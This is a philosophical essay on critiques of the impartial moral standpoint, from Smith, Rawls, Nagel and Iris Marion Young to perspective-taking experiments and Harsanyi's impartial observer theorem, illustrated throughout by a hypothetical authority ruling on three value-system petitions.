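# Critiques of the Impartial Moral Standpoint, and What They Leave of Impartiality

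## What an impartial moral standpoint is supposed to be

Moral impartiality means judging without favouring any person or group for reasons that morality counts as irrelevant. Many moral philosophers since the eighteenth century have held that the right judgment is the one somebody would reach from a standpoint that favours nobody. They have described this standpoint as that of a neutral spectator, a perfectly informed observer, or people who bargain without knowing who they are. Critics reply that nobody can take up such a standpoint, that the descriptions of it make no sense, or that the supposedly neutral outlook belongs to one particular group.

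The dispute matters in practice wherever someone holds power over people with other values. Suppose an authority, whose members have values of their own, must decide which value systems may shape the long-term future. A value system is a more or less coherent view of what is worth bringing about, held by a person, a community or a movement. The authority can grant or refuse each one a share, meaning resources and room to live by it for a very long time.

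Suppose three groups petition the authority. A hedonist movement wants to fill its share with as many minds enjoying simple pleasures as the resources will support, and with no art, science or ambition. A religious community wants to live by its faith undisturbed, but gives its children no way to leave. A third group wants to use its share to punish the descendants of its enemies. Most people would probably refuse the third petition at once, hesitate over the second, and find the first either harmless or a dreadful waste. It is hard to say which of these reactions the authority may act on and which are only its own taste.

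### Impartial in what respect, and between whom

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined "impartial" in purely formal terms. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses, someone is impartial towards a group, G, in a given respect when it makes no difference to what she does in that respect which members of G will gain or lose by it. So anyone who calls a judge impartial needs to specify the respect and the group. For example, a professor on a hiring committee may be impartial between the candidates, whom she ranks by merit, and between her own children, whom she does not rank, while openly preferring her children to other people's.

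Impartiality in this sense is not yet moral. A deranged killer who picks his victims for their resemblance to some celebrity is impartial as to their religion and occupation. A father who tosses a coin to decide which son inherits an heirloom is impartial between the sons, but he does wrong if he has already promised it to one of them. The authority could satisfy Gert's definition by drawing lots among the three petitioners. One time in three, it would then hand the descendants over to the people who want to punish them. Its choice would still be impartial by the definition, because G contained only the petitioners, and neither the descendants nor the children had petitioned.

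The definition lacks a claim about which considerations *ought* to make no difference. Calling a judgment "unbiased" tacitly assumes such a claim, since we call an influence a bias only when we think it should not be there. Moral impartiality is therefore a substantive and contested idea, and much of the argument about it is over who gets to decide which considerations those are.

### Applying rules, guiding acts, assessing rules

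In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Brad Hooker distinguishes three possible roles for impartiality: governing how we apply moral rules, guiding our acts directly, and governing how we assess the rules themselves.

Almost nobody objects to applying good rules impartially. Hooker corrects Gert on this point, because many good rules require us to consider who benefits, such as the rule that people should be paid in proportion to what they contributed. On Hooker's account, applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions in the rule itself. His character Ivan fails to do this when he divides the product of a joint effort by contribution. He stays within the reasonable meanings of "contribution", but he ranks strength above planning because he likes strong people. The authority could cheat in the same way with a rule that every value system must let its members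 leave, by reading "leave" strictly for the religious community and loosely for a community it liked better.

Impartial benevolence as a direct guide to acts means that a benefit to a stranger weighs exactly as much as an equal benefit to oneself or one's child. Hooker thinks this absurd as a rule for the whole of life, because taken literally it would require you to give up both kidneys and your heart to save three people, and to divert your employer's money to Oxfam whenever you could get away with it. We may favour friends and family with our own time and money up to a point, though one more minute of happy life for your mother does not outweigh a decade for a stranger. But we may favour them only with what is ours. Hooker takes from John Cottingham the observation that a judge who decides in her cousin's favour, or a Pope who makes his nephew a cardinal, gives away something held in trust.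 Whoever runs the UN's food programme must count everyone's welfare equally, within the limits set by prohibitions on murder, fraud and the like. The deciding authority is plainly in the same position as these officials. It does not own the future, so the standard defences of partiality, which appeal to love and friendship, do not excuse it for favouring anyone.

Impartiality is hardest to define when people are assessing rules. Hooker imagines Stephan, who campaigns for a moral code because it will favour his own sub-group and then applies it with perfect fairness. Hooker shows that the obvious remedy, requiring people to assess rules agent-neutrally by setting aside their special attachments, is too weak. One assessor believes that the best songwriters are the most admirable people and judges every rule by its effect on them; another does the same for sports stars. Neither is a songwriter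 or an athlete, or close to one, so both are agent-neutral. Yet they will almost never agree, and both end up with rules that excuse a favoured few from helping anybody else.

Hooker calls equal weight for equal benefits the most obvious form of impartial concern, and this standard would exclude both assessors. Yet he grants that fairness to the deserving, the needy or the worst off also has a claim, and he withdraws his earlier argument that priority for the worse off fails as a form of impartiality. He also concedes that no appeal to impartiality can by itself settle which distinctions are fundamentally important. This limit matters if the authority turns down the hedonists because it thinks a future of simple pleasure is a waste. Nobody on the authority gains by the refusal, and its reason doesn't involve any friend or relation. Formally, the authority is in the same position as the admirer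 of songwriters, and if its judgment is any better than his, something other than impartiality has to explain why.

### Models of the standpoint

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith compares moral judgment to eyesight. From his desk, a whole landscape seems to fit inside the window, and he knows its real size only because he has learned to imagine seeing both from the same distance. Our own interests likewise seem larger to us than other people's. A humane European who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but if he heard that an earthquake had swallowed China, he would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly. To compare the two losses properly, he must view them as "a third person" who has no connection with either party. Smith's impartial spectator is therefore free of self-love and personal stake, and Nir Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal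 Observer Theory* also removes misinformation. The spectator is still a human being with feelings, who learned to judge by living among people who judged him. He does not want everyone to care equally about everyone. Smith thought that a man who felt no more for his own son's death than for the death of another man's son would be a bad father. The spectator also does not simply add up gains and losses, since he forbids the poor man to steal from the rich one even when the theft would do more good than harm.

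Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, took much more away from the impartial judge. From what he called the point of view of the universe, it makes no difference whose good is at stake. The axioms he considered self-evident in *Methods of Ethics* include one of justice, that similar cases ought to be treated similarly, and one of rational benevolence, which he thought utilitarianism needed as its basis. His judge loses every attachment, including the ordinary preference for himself, but keeps his reason and some idea of what is good, because otherwise he would have nothing to count. Sidgwick's own idea of the good was happiness, so his judge might favor the hedonist petitioners.

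Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, published in 1952, holds that to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer is consistent, knows every non-moral fact and can picture every consequence vividly. He has no particular interests and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him, no emotions. Firth accepted that a plausible account of such a being would be "a partial description of God". Critics wonder why someone who wants nothing and feels nothing would approve of anything. A defender can add compassion and wisdom to the observer's traits, but the theory then starts to become circular, because we would have to know which judgments are wise before we could tell what the observer would decide.

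John Rawls removed knowledge from the impartial standpoint, whereas Firth had added it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people in an "original position" who choose the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance. They know a great deal about history and the world, but not who they will be, what place they will hold or what they will think a good life is. Rawls deliberately leaves them self-interested. Each wants to do well, and because she could turn out to be anybody, she has to look after everyone's interests. If such people had to judge the three petitions, they would not know whether they would be contented hedonists, children of the closed community or descendants of the third group's enemies, so they would presumably vote against the punishments. Rawls meant the device for the basic principles of justice within a single society. This limit matters when a decision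 also burdens people outside that society.

Thomas Nagel gave the ideal its most famous name, the view from nowhere, meaning a conception of the world that does not depend on anyone's particular position in it. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, said he would defend the objectivity of ethics, and his book *The View from Nowhere* followed in 1986. Sonia Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, explains the method as a series of steps back. I notice that my viewpoint is one of many, I form a conception of the world that contains me as one agent among others, and from there I can no longer claim that what matters to me matters more. The reasons that remain after these steps are all those a person can state in general terms, including reasons that refer back to the person who has them, such as each parent's reason to look after her own child.

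Critics of impartiality have less to object to in Nagel than his title suggests. He insisted that the detached view leaves out something real, namely how things are for the creatures who experience them, and he rejected the kind of ethics that tries to remove perspective from value as far as possible. He wrote that "every choice is two choices", one about what to do and one about what should happen, and he doubted that we could ever fully reconcile them.

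### Unattainable, incoherent, parochial or harmful

Critics make four different charges against the impartial standpoint and often treat them as one. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, who called the ideal of impartiality "an idealist fiction", made more than one of them in a single passage. The charges would have quite different consequences for the standpoint's authority, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, if impartiality is really the outlook of propertied men, then some people already hold it, so it cannot be unattainable.

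The standpoint seems plainly unattainable if it requires omniscience. Marilyn Friedman adds that a person who did reach it would have no independent way to confirm that she had. Jason Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers that this confuses a standard with a procedure. The theory is an account of what makes an act right. To apply it, we need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, and we don't have to become the observer to do that, any more than a zoologist needs echolocation to predict what a bat will do. We may use whatever helps, including the conversations Friedman recommends for exposing biases we cannot see in ourselves.

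I think this reply works better in some cases than in others. It is convincing for torture, which is Kawall's own example, and would also work for the group that wants to punish descendants. It is much less convincing for the hedonists, because decent and well-informed people disagree about them and there is no independent way to tell whose predictions are reliable. So if the charge is true, the authority is never entitled to claim that it has reached the impartial standpoint, and it should distrust its own confidence, but it may still try to get closer.

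Incoherence would do far more damage than unattainability, because people can get closer to a standpoint they will never reach, but not to one that is logically impossible. The charge is that the description makes demands that exclude one another, such as an observer who has no concerns and yet cares how matters turn out, or a view from no position that still grasps what every position is like from the inside. If the charge is right, "more impartial" cannot mean "nearer to the standpoint", and the authority needs some other account of what makes one ruling fairer than another. The extent of the damage depends on the model, though. An argument that a being without emotions could not judge at all applies to Firth's observer but not to Smith's spectator, who has emotions.

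The charge of parochialism is that the standpoint reflects the outlook of a particular group. Seyla Benhabib argued that theorists from Hobbes to Rawls took white men of property or profession as the model of a human being, and Amartya Sen complains that Rawls's procedure considers only the views of a fixed group. Ben-Moshe sees a similar danger in Smith's account, since a spectator formed in a slaveholding society might carefully weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only slaveholders among them. Proof of such bias would discredit the verdicts it had distorted and give the authority a reason to hear from the children and the descendants as well as the petitioners. It would not discredit impartiality, because to object that a procedure left out the slaves is to object that it was not impartial enough. Including more people does not answer a tougher version of the charge, which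 holds that the demand to include everyone is itself the product of one culture.

The last charge is that aiming at the impartial standpoint might make people judge worse. This could be true even if the standpoint were coherent, reachable and not just one group's view. People who believe they have set their biases aside may stop looking for them, and officials may learn to present a ruling group's preferences as impartial. Bernard Williams was concerned with harm closer to home. He thought that a man who even considers sacrificing his wife to impersonal justice has already made a moral mistake. Hooker is not worried about this kind of excessive impartiality, since few people neglect their families for the sake of strangers. That is a fair answer to Williams, but it doesn't address the officials, who would be too partial while claiming to be impartial. If they are the real danger, the ideal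 may still correctly describe a fair ruling, but the authority would be foolish to rely on its members' efforts to think impartially. It would do better to give the people affected some power to object.

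## The argument that nobody can reason from outside every situation

In chapter 4 of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990; translated in a Brazilian journal as *O ideal da imparcialidade e o público cívico*, 2012), Iris Marion Young argued that the impartial standpoint is unattainable. Earlier feminist critics, such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings, had held that impartial principles suit courts, bureaucracies and markets but not families and friendships. Young thought this conceded too much. She held that the ideal does not suit any concrete moral setting, including the decisions of public officials.

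Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A person judges impartially, in the sense moral theorists have given the word, only if she is detached, dispassionate and universal. To be detached, she must abstract from the particular experiences and histories that make up the case. To be dispassionate, she must abstract from feelings, desires and commitments, her own and other people's. To be universal, she must abstract from her affiliations and social perspective, so that any rational person could take up the same viewpoint.
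2. Nobody can reason about a substantive moral question without understanding what it is about, and this understanding always draws on some particular social and historical setting. So nobody is fully detached.
3. Nobody has a motive to settle a moral question unless the outcome matters to her. So nobody who actually judges is dispassionate.
4. Every actual moral viewpoint is therefore situated, meaning that the history, social position and commitments of the person who holds it have shaped it.
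5. A situated viewpoint cannot be universal. It can neither stand apart from all the other viewpoints nor take them all in.
6. So nobody can judge impartially in the sense defined at the start.

Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion must reject the definition or at least one of three premises: that understanding needs a setting, that judging needs a personal motive, and that a situated view cannot be universal.

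### What the impartial reasoner leaves out

Young traced our failure to be impartial to a way of thinking, rather than to human weaknesses such as selfishness or tiredness. She called it the "logic of identity", a term she took from the German philosopher Theodor Adorno. People who think this way explain different things by finding one principle or essence that those things share. But any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so people who put them into one category have to leave out the properties that don't fit. They then rank what they kept above what they left out, and so turn degrees of likeness into pairs of opposites, such as essence and accident, or normal and deviant.

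Young thought this habit leads people to deny difference in morality in three ways. They deny that situations are particular when they treat every case by the same rules, ideally a single one. They deny feeling when they count all desires and attachments as equally irrelevant to a judgment. Most importantly, they deny that there are many moral subjects. If everyone who reasons properly arrives at the same viewpoint, one reasoner is enough. Young compared him to a solitary god who weighs the evidence in silence. The reasoner need not listen to anybody, since he believes he has already taken every perspective into account.

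Young made this complaint against Rawls, although Rawls himself criticised utilitarians for merging separate people's desires into one system, and had the people behind his veil of ignorance choose principles for themselves. Young argued that these people never talk to each other, and that because they are indifferent to one another, none of them can be moved by hearing what somebody else wants. Rawls even suggested imagining a messenger who carries proposals between them and tells them when they have agreed. Stephen Darwall, who proposed a thicker veil that also hides any preferences not common to all rational agents, accepted that only one chooser would then be left behind it. If the authority reasoned in this way, it could rule on the closed religious community without speaking to any of the children, and would believe it had missed nothing.

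The complaint about not listening is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the much more doubtful theory about categories. Every concept leaves something out. Young accepted this and said that her target was the further ambition to bring all categories under one first principle. That is a fair description of Sidgwick's utilitarianism but not of a moral code with several principles. Even a single rule can require close attention to particulars. For example, nobody can apply the rule that aid should go to those who need it most without learning a great deal about each person's circumstances. A judge's omissions matter only if they were relevant, and the logic of identity does not help us tell whether they were.

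### Nagel's concession and Williams's first person

Young used Nagel's concession that the detached view leaves something out to argue against the ambition to take in everything. Someone who seeks an objective view sets aside the particular perspectives he started from and reclassifies them as mere appearances. But the fact that people have these appearances is part of reality. To know all of reality, he would have to grasp each perspective from the inside, which he cannot do while detached from them all.

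This argument shows that an objective description is incomplete. It doesn't show that every judgment based on such a description favours somebody. The authority can know that it would be wrong to punish people for what their ancestors did without knowing exactly how the punishment would feel to each of them. The gap matters more with the hedonists, because what their life would be like from the inside is a large part of the evidence about whether it is worth having. (Whether an observer with no preferences of his own could compare such a life with others, even if he did see it from the inside, is a further difficulty.)

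Young relied on Bernard Williams for the claim that judging needs a personal motive. Williams held that when I wonder whether something is true, the question isn't especially about me, and anybody could ask it in my place. But in practical deliberation, I am the one who will act and change the world, and my desires and this deliberation will be among the causes of my action, so nobody else can stand in for me. Young inferred that people have no reason to resolve a moral dilemma unless they have a particular and passionate interest in the outcome.

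The inference seems too quick, because a decision can be mine without my reasons being about me. A judge who passes sentence causes what happens to the prisoner, and she may care a great deal about the result, but her concern may be that the sentence is fair. Young is right that judges are not dispassionate, since a passion for fairness is still a passion. But it doesn't follow that anyone who judges must prefer one party to the other, since Smith's spectator has feelings but no stake in the case.

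Young also complained that philosophers can describe the impartial standpoint only by telling stories. Nagel imagined having his senses cut off while his brain received words and pictures about the world and about what other people had seen, which would give him a conception of the world without a perspective on it. Bruce Ackerman imagined settlers who land on a new planet and must agree how to share manna, a substance that can turn into anything anyone wants. Their one rule of debate is that nobody may give as a reason that he or his ideas are better than anybody else's, and a Commander decides when a speaker has broken it. Young observed that the Commander must himself be impartial. The dialogue gives an impartial result because Ackerman put an impartial referee in it.

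Kawall's distinction between a standard and a procedure helps here, since a standard can be correct even if we can describe it only by telling a story. But the Commander points to a real problem. Under his rule, the authority could not refuse the hedonists on the ground that art and science are better than simple pleasure. Somebody has to decide whether that restriction is fair or absurd, and the Commander cannot settle this by enforcing the rule.

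### Checking for bias without a God's-eye view

Marilyn Friedman's objection, in *The Impracticality of Impartiality* (1989), would hold even if the standpoint were attainable. Suppose a member of the authority believes that she has set aside all her biases. She would believe this even if she had overlooked one. Her colleagues may agree with her because they share it. She also can't check her verdict against an impartial judge's, because she would already need to know what the impartial verdict is. Friedman proposed removing particular biases that we can name instead of aiming to be free of all bias.

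People can test for a bias once they have named it. If the authority suspects that it is lenient towards religions that resemble its members' own, it can swap the names of the faiths in two petitions and see whether its rulings change. It can then make the modest but checkable claim that it is less biased in this respect than it was last year. This method can't detect biases that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to let outsiders help name them. It also works only for influences that we already count as biases, so the authority can't use it to find out whether its preference for art over simple pleasure is one.

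Other critics doubt that a God's-eye view would help us even if we could consult it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Margaret Urban Walker (1991) for the worry that an idealised judge may be so remote from actual people's lives and concerns that her judgments are largely irrelevant to how they ought to live. For example, an ideal observer who is loyal to her own country cannot guide people who don't share her allegiance. But if she has no loyalties, it is hard to see how she can guide anyone, since most of us have to decide what to do as somebody's friend, daughter or fellow citizen.

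This worry is more serious for private life than for the authority, whose members ought to set their loyalties aside. But remoteness causes the authority a different problem. An all-knowing observer would know whether the closed community will start letting its children leave in two hundred years' time, so she would have no use for a rule about what to do when nobody can tell. The authority needs such a rule more than anything else, because almost everything about the long-term future is uncertain to it. Its members could sensibly ask what the observer would recommend to people who know as little as they do. But to answer that, they have to think about their own ignorance and likely mistakes, and the observer's perfect knowledge doesn't help them do that.

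### A view from everywhere

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin accepted much of the case against detachment but tried to defend impartiality against it. In 1989 she reinterpreted Rawls's original position as a way of thinking about each position in society in turn. As Young presents the proposal, the reasoner depends on feeling, because she has to empathise with people in every position before she can say which arrangement is just. She seeks impartiality by taking up every point of view instead of standing outside them all. A member of the authority would imagine being a contented hedonist, then a believer in the closed community, then one of its restless children, then a descendant of the third group's enemies, and would look for a ruling that she could accept as any of them.

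Young replied that this version is no more achievable than the one it replaces, because it still assumes that one person can adopt everybody's point of view, starting from her own history and experience. Where class, race, ethnicity, gender, sexuality or age give people different social positions, Young held that one person cannot completely empathise with another and adopt her viewpoint. If that were possible, she argued, the positions would not be different. She did not claim that people cannot understand one another at all, and she said explicitly that their differences are not absolute.

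This is partly a claim about what people can do, so psychological evidence can bear on it. In the most extensive test, *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when they try to see things from the other person's point of view. The researchers described one of eight such tests to each of 336 people, and about 68 per cent predicted that those who tried to take the other person's point of view would do better.

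In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers. They tried to read emotions from faces, eyes or postures, to tell real smiles from fake ones, or to detect lies. One group received the instruction to imagine being the other person and a control group received no special instruction. The imaginers reported trying harder to take the other's perspective, and they usually took longer, but they were slightly less accurate. In the next nine experiments, most participants predicted what their partner, or a stranger whom they had just met, would think of various activities, films, jokes, works of art or opinions. The imaginers again did no better, and on one of three measures they did worse. Over all 25 experiments the effect of imagining on accuracy was d = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. (The statistic d expresses the difference between two groups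 in standard deviations, and people conventionally call 0.2 small.)

Imagining did make people rely less on their own perspective. In a test about a girl who doesn't know that her sister has moved her violin, the imaginers were less likely to assume that she would look for it where they knew it was. But the perspective they adopted instead was no more accurate. This matters for Okin's method, because a reasoner who has visibly moved away from her own viewpoint may believe that she has arrived at someone else's.

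The final experiment compared imagining with asking. Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 heterosexual couples, together for ten years on average, and had one partner predict how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then converted what they had heard into ratings on a seven-point scale.

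| What the predictor did | Average error in scale points | Correlation with the partner's answers | Exactly right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.90 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 3.95 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 0.65 | 7.43 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 0.66 | 6.35 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.60 |

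Asking about every statement cut the average error by about 40 per cent. Imagining increased it, significantly on this measure but not on the other two. None of the predictors seemed to know how well they had done. On average they thought they had got nearly 14 answers exactly right, when they had got about six, and those who had asked were not noticeably more confident than those who had imagined. This is a small-scale example of Friedman's problem. If people can't tell from the inside whether they have understood a husband or wife, members of the authority should not trust their sense of having understood a stranger's way of life.

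The experiments support Young's preference for conversation better than they support her explanation of why empathy fails. She expected it to fail mainly across differences such as class and race, but the researchers did not compare pairs who differed in these ways with pairs who did not. Imagining the other person's perspective did not help even long-standing partners. The control groups were also trying to predict what somebody else thought, so the comparison shows only that a deliberate effort of imagination added nothing to what people do anyway. Such an effort might still help an official who would otherwise not think about the other person at all, as Eyal and colleagues acknowledge. Okin's reasoner also needs to know how a social arrangement would burden people, while the experiments asked about matters such as whether someone would enjoy a year in Paris.

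*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports later studies at Tilburg University in which participants could choose whether to ask questions, so these are not direct replications. In one, 46 people predicted how happy a partner would be with various divisions of money. Only 12 asked the partner anything, and those 12 predicted no better than the others, perhaps because everyone already knows how it feels to get the smaller share. In two further studies, about the prices of products and about attitudes on a range of topics, most people asked something, and those who asked predicted better. But few asked thoroughly (23 per cent in one study and 12.5 per cent in the other), and telling people that asking was the best strategy did not make them ask more. Erle and Funk did find a slight gain in recognising emotions in one preregistered experiment, but their participants adopted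 another person's viewpoint in space rather than imagining his thoughts.

The authority should therefore not rely on its members' curiosity to prompt hearings. It should also ask about the specific matter in dispute, since the couples improved only on the statements they had discussed. Those statements were chosen to be unrelated, so in ordinary life some insight might carry over. But people may lie or not know their own minds, and a child who has never met an outsider may be unable to say what she is missing. The descendants do not exist yet, so the authority can only imagine what they would say, or ask living people in a similar position and hope that the likeness holds.

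### Two steps that do not follow

Inferring "not universal" from "situated" confuses where a judgment comes from with whom it holds for. Suppose a woman believes that nobody should suffer for an ancestor's crimes, and believes it because her own family did. Her view is situated, and with a happier family history she might never have thought about the matter. But her judgment may still be correct about the descendants in the third petition, whom she will never meet, and people with different histories can examine her reasons and accept them. Young is right that no situated judge takes in every viewpoint. But a judgment holds for other people if their viewpoints contain no good objection to it, and a judge can sometimes have grounds for believing this without having occupied every viewpoint.

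Young could reply that not everybody can check a moral judgment as they can a sum, because people who don't know a form of life often misunderstand the question. An outsider may see an unlocked gate in the closed community and conclude that the children are free to go. A girl who would lose her parents and every friend by walking through it knows that they are not. The reply is persuasive about cases like this one, and it gives the authority a reason to suspect its own judgment wherever the facts depend on local knowledge. But it doesn't support a general rule that situated judgments hold only for those who share the situation. Such a rule would also undermine Young's own thesis, since she wrote from the situation of an American political theorist and claimed that impartiality is the wrong ideal in every concrete moral context.

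In her rejoinder to Okin, she similarly infers from the failure of complete empathy that the whole method fails. But social positions would still differ if people understood each other across them, because understanding a position is different from occupying it. A doctor who understood perfectly what it is like to be her patient would still be the doctor. Nobody completely adopts another person's viewpoint, but Okin's reasoner only has to understand people well enough to notice when an arrangement treats some of them badly, and understanding comes in degrees. The couples who used any strategy they liked made predictions that correlated with their partners' answers at only 0.50, but asking raised the figure to 0.81. A method that improves accuracy that much is worth having even if nobody's predictions become perfect.

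So the argument succeeds against a judge who claims to be detached, dispassionate and universal all at once, and against anyone who thinks he can judge impartially alone. It does not refute the plainer idea of judging without favour on irrelevant grounds, which never required a judge to reason from outside every situation. Young also argued that claims to impartiality serve dominant groups, and showing that people can be partly impartial does not answer that objection.

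### What Young keeps

Young agreed that anyone who reasons morally must take some distance from her immediate impulses and interests, and consider how they bear on other people and what would follow from acting on them. She denied only that this distance has to be total. She also held on to the equal moral worth of all persons. She distinguished universality as inclusion, in which everyone takes part in moral and social life, from universality as generality, in which everyone adopts one general viewpoint and leaves affiliations and feelings behind. She accepted the demand for inclusion and thought that the demand for generality had often excluded people.

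Young saw no need for the general viewpoint because she thought its defenders had posed a false choice. They assume that people reason either selfishly or impartially, so only an impartial standpoint can lead them out of selfishness. Young thought that meeting other people already does so, because those people insist that their needs be recognised. In a later chapter, *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she described a similar pair of alternatives in theories of democracy, where citizens either compete as self-regarding interest groups or set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common.

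Young preferred a communicative ethics, developed from the work of Jürgen Habermas, in which people work out what is right by discussing it under conditions of equal power, with nobody's interests suppressed. She thought Habermas himself slipped back towards a neutral standpoint when he allowed only "generalisable" interests to count, if he meant interests that everybody shares. On the reading she favoured, an interest is generalisable if others can recognise it without violating anyone's rights or subjecting anyone to domination, even if only one group has it. The religious community's wish to live by its faith would pass this test, though nobody outside shares it. Its wish to keep the children from leaving would fail, as would the third group's wish to punish. The hedonists seem to pass, unless creating minds that are incapable of wanting anything more is a kind of domination.

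Young drew on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin to explain how discussion changes what people ask for. Because my needs can't be met unless others act, I have to turn "I want" into "I am entitled to" and defend the claim by standards that they accept too. Young added that a selfish person who refuses to listen will not be heard herself. Both mechanisms work among people who depend on each other. But the authority's petitioners need its permission and have nothing it needs, so it can stop listening without losing anything. For its members to learn from the people they rule on, somebody will have to give those people a right to be heard that the authority cannot withdraw.

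## Whether a perfect observer could compare lives without preferences of its own

Suppose someone reached the standpoint that Young thought unattainable, and knew every fact about every life, including how it feels to the person living it. The standpoint could settle disputes only if this observer reached a verdict and anyone else who fit the same description would reach the same one.

### Full information and no character

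Richard Brandt objected that an observer without interests or emotions, like Firth's, would seem indifferent. C. D. Broad objected that defining the observer as someone who judges properly is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the same circularity in John Stuart Mill's view that an impartial person is moved only by the considerations that ought to move her. Giving the observer concrete concerns, such as a love of knowledge or a dread of pain, avoids the circularity but makes her partial to whatever she cares about. An observer who cared most about pleasure would grant the hedonists' petition, and one who cared most about achievement would refuse it, even if both were fully informed.

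Kawall (2012), in *Meaningful Lives, Ideal Observers, and Views from Nowhere*, argues that philosophers who appeal to an ideal observer's viewpoint describe what she knows but neglect her character. A malevolent being who loathes love and enjoys suffering could know everything about the universe, and so could a severely depressed one who values nothing. A being with no character at all would not compare lives, because she would have no wish to, and knowing that other creatures value things would not give her that wish.

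This helps explain how Nagel and Peter Singer could appeal to the same viewpoint and reach different conclusions. Nagel thought that human projects look arbitrary from there, while Singer thought that relieving suffering looks urgent. Kawall replies that neither reaction follows from the information alone. Nagel had anticipated the objection that complete detachment would leave no values, and answered that a detached observer finds too many, because it takes in every creature's concerns at once. But a cruel observer could take in all those concerns and want to thwart them. Kawall also suspects that the metaphor of eyesight misleads us. People look smaller from further away, but a being with unlimited attention need not think them less important.

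Kawall's own solution is to rely on virtuous observers. This rules out the malevolent observer, but the authority would still have to decide whether a virtuous person values art above simple pleasure, which is the question it wanted the observer to answer.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi, who first proposed the idea in 1953, seemed to have found a way between indifference and partiality. His observer has no place of her own in society, but she borrows everyone's tastes in turn. To judge a social situation, she imagines that she has an equal chance of being each of the people in it. If there are n people, the chance of being any one of them is 1/n, and she would have that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. His impartial observer theorem rests on four conditions:

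1. The observer's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. She can rank any two lotteries, her rankings are transitive, no prize is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same chance of some third prize into two lotteries never changes which of them she prefers.
2. Each person's own preferences among lotteries obey the same axioms.
3. When the observer compares being person i in one situation with being person i in another, she agrees with person i. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.
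4. The observer gives every person the same chance, 1/n.

The first condition lets us assign a number U(x, i) to being person i in situation x, so that the observer always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. To her, situation x simply is a lottery that offers each of U(x, 1) to U(x, n) with a chance of 1/n. Its value is therefore

W(x) = (1/n) × [U(x, 1) + U(x, 2) + … + U(x, n)]

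and she ranks societies by their average utility. The second and third conditions connect these numbers to what people themselves want. If u_i is a utility function for person i's own preferences, then U(x, i) = a_i × u_i(x) + b_i, where a_i is some positive number.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark have questioned whether the result has much to do with utilitarianism, because the numbers represent choices among lotteries and may not measure how well off anybody is. Even if they do measure it, no person's own preferences fix the weights a_i, which determine how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. (The constants b_i cancel out when the observer compares two situations.) The weights come from the observer's preferences between being one person and being another, so the theorem gives a unique verdict only if all observers have the same preferences of this kind.

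The principle of acceptance also helps the hedonist petitioners a good deal. When the observer imagines being one of their contented minds, she has to adopt its tastes, and by those tastes nothing is missing, so she can never object that the life is a waste. This gives an advantage to anyone who can create minds that are easy to satisfy, although creating more of them does not by itself raise the score, because the observer averages.

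### Preferring to be somebody else

An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person, with that person's tastes, in another. Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can have one. Suppose that Makena prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. Makena knows that she cannot be Laurence, so the second alternative seems obviously impossible. Matthew Adler therefore treated such "preferences" as judgments about who is better off. Alex Voorhoeve suggested asking what Makena would prefer to learn about herself if amnesia kept her from knowing who she was.

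Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that neither manoeuvre is needed. They start from John Perry's story of following a trail of spilled sugar round a supermarket. Perry knew that somebody was making a mess, but he straightened the sack in his own trolley only when he realised that *he* was. Similarly, a madman called Heimson may believe that he is David Hume without believing that Heimson is Hume. Philosophers represent such thoughts with "centred worlds", which are pairs of a possible world and an individual within it. Makena's extended preference ranks one such pair above another. She can have this preference without forgetting who she is, because people can prefer what they know to be false, as when someone who is ill would prefer to be well.

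So the idea of an observer with extended preferences is coherent. Whether two such observers would agree is a different question.

### Whether all observers would agree

Harsanyi argued from psychology that people would choose alike between lives if the descriptions of those lives included the causes of people's preferences. If one person would rather lead a life of adventure and another a life of quiet contemplation, something in their genes or upbringing caused the difference. With those causes included, both people would compare being an adventurer, with an adventurer's tastes and history, to being a contemplative, with a contemplative's tastes and history.

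Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, exposes the mistake with a simple formula. A woman likes comfort (c) and excitement (e), and cares more about comfort as she grows older. At age t, this function represents her preferences:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Take c = 60 and e = 40. Between the ages of 50 and 60, U rises from 3.89 to 3.93 (using natural logarithms). But we can multiply the function by 100/t without changing how it ranks comfort and excitement at any age, and the new function falls from 7.78 to 6.55 over the same ten years. We therefore can't infer from the rise that she likes ageing, or from the fall that she dislikes it, because the function describes how her preferences for comfort and excitement depend on her age, not any preference about age itself.

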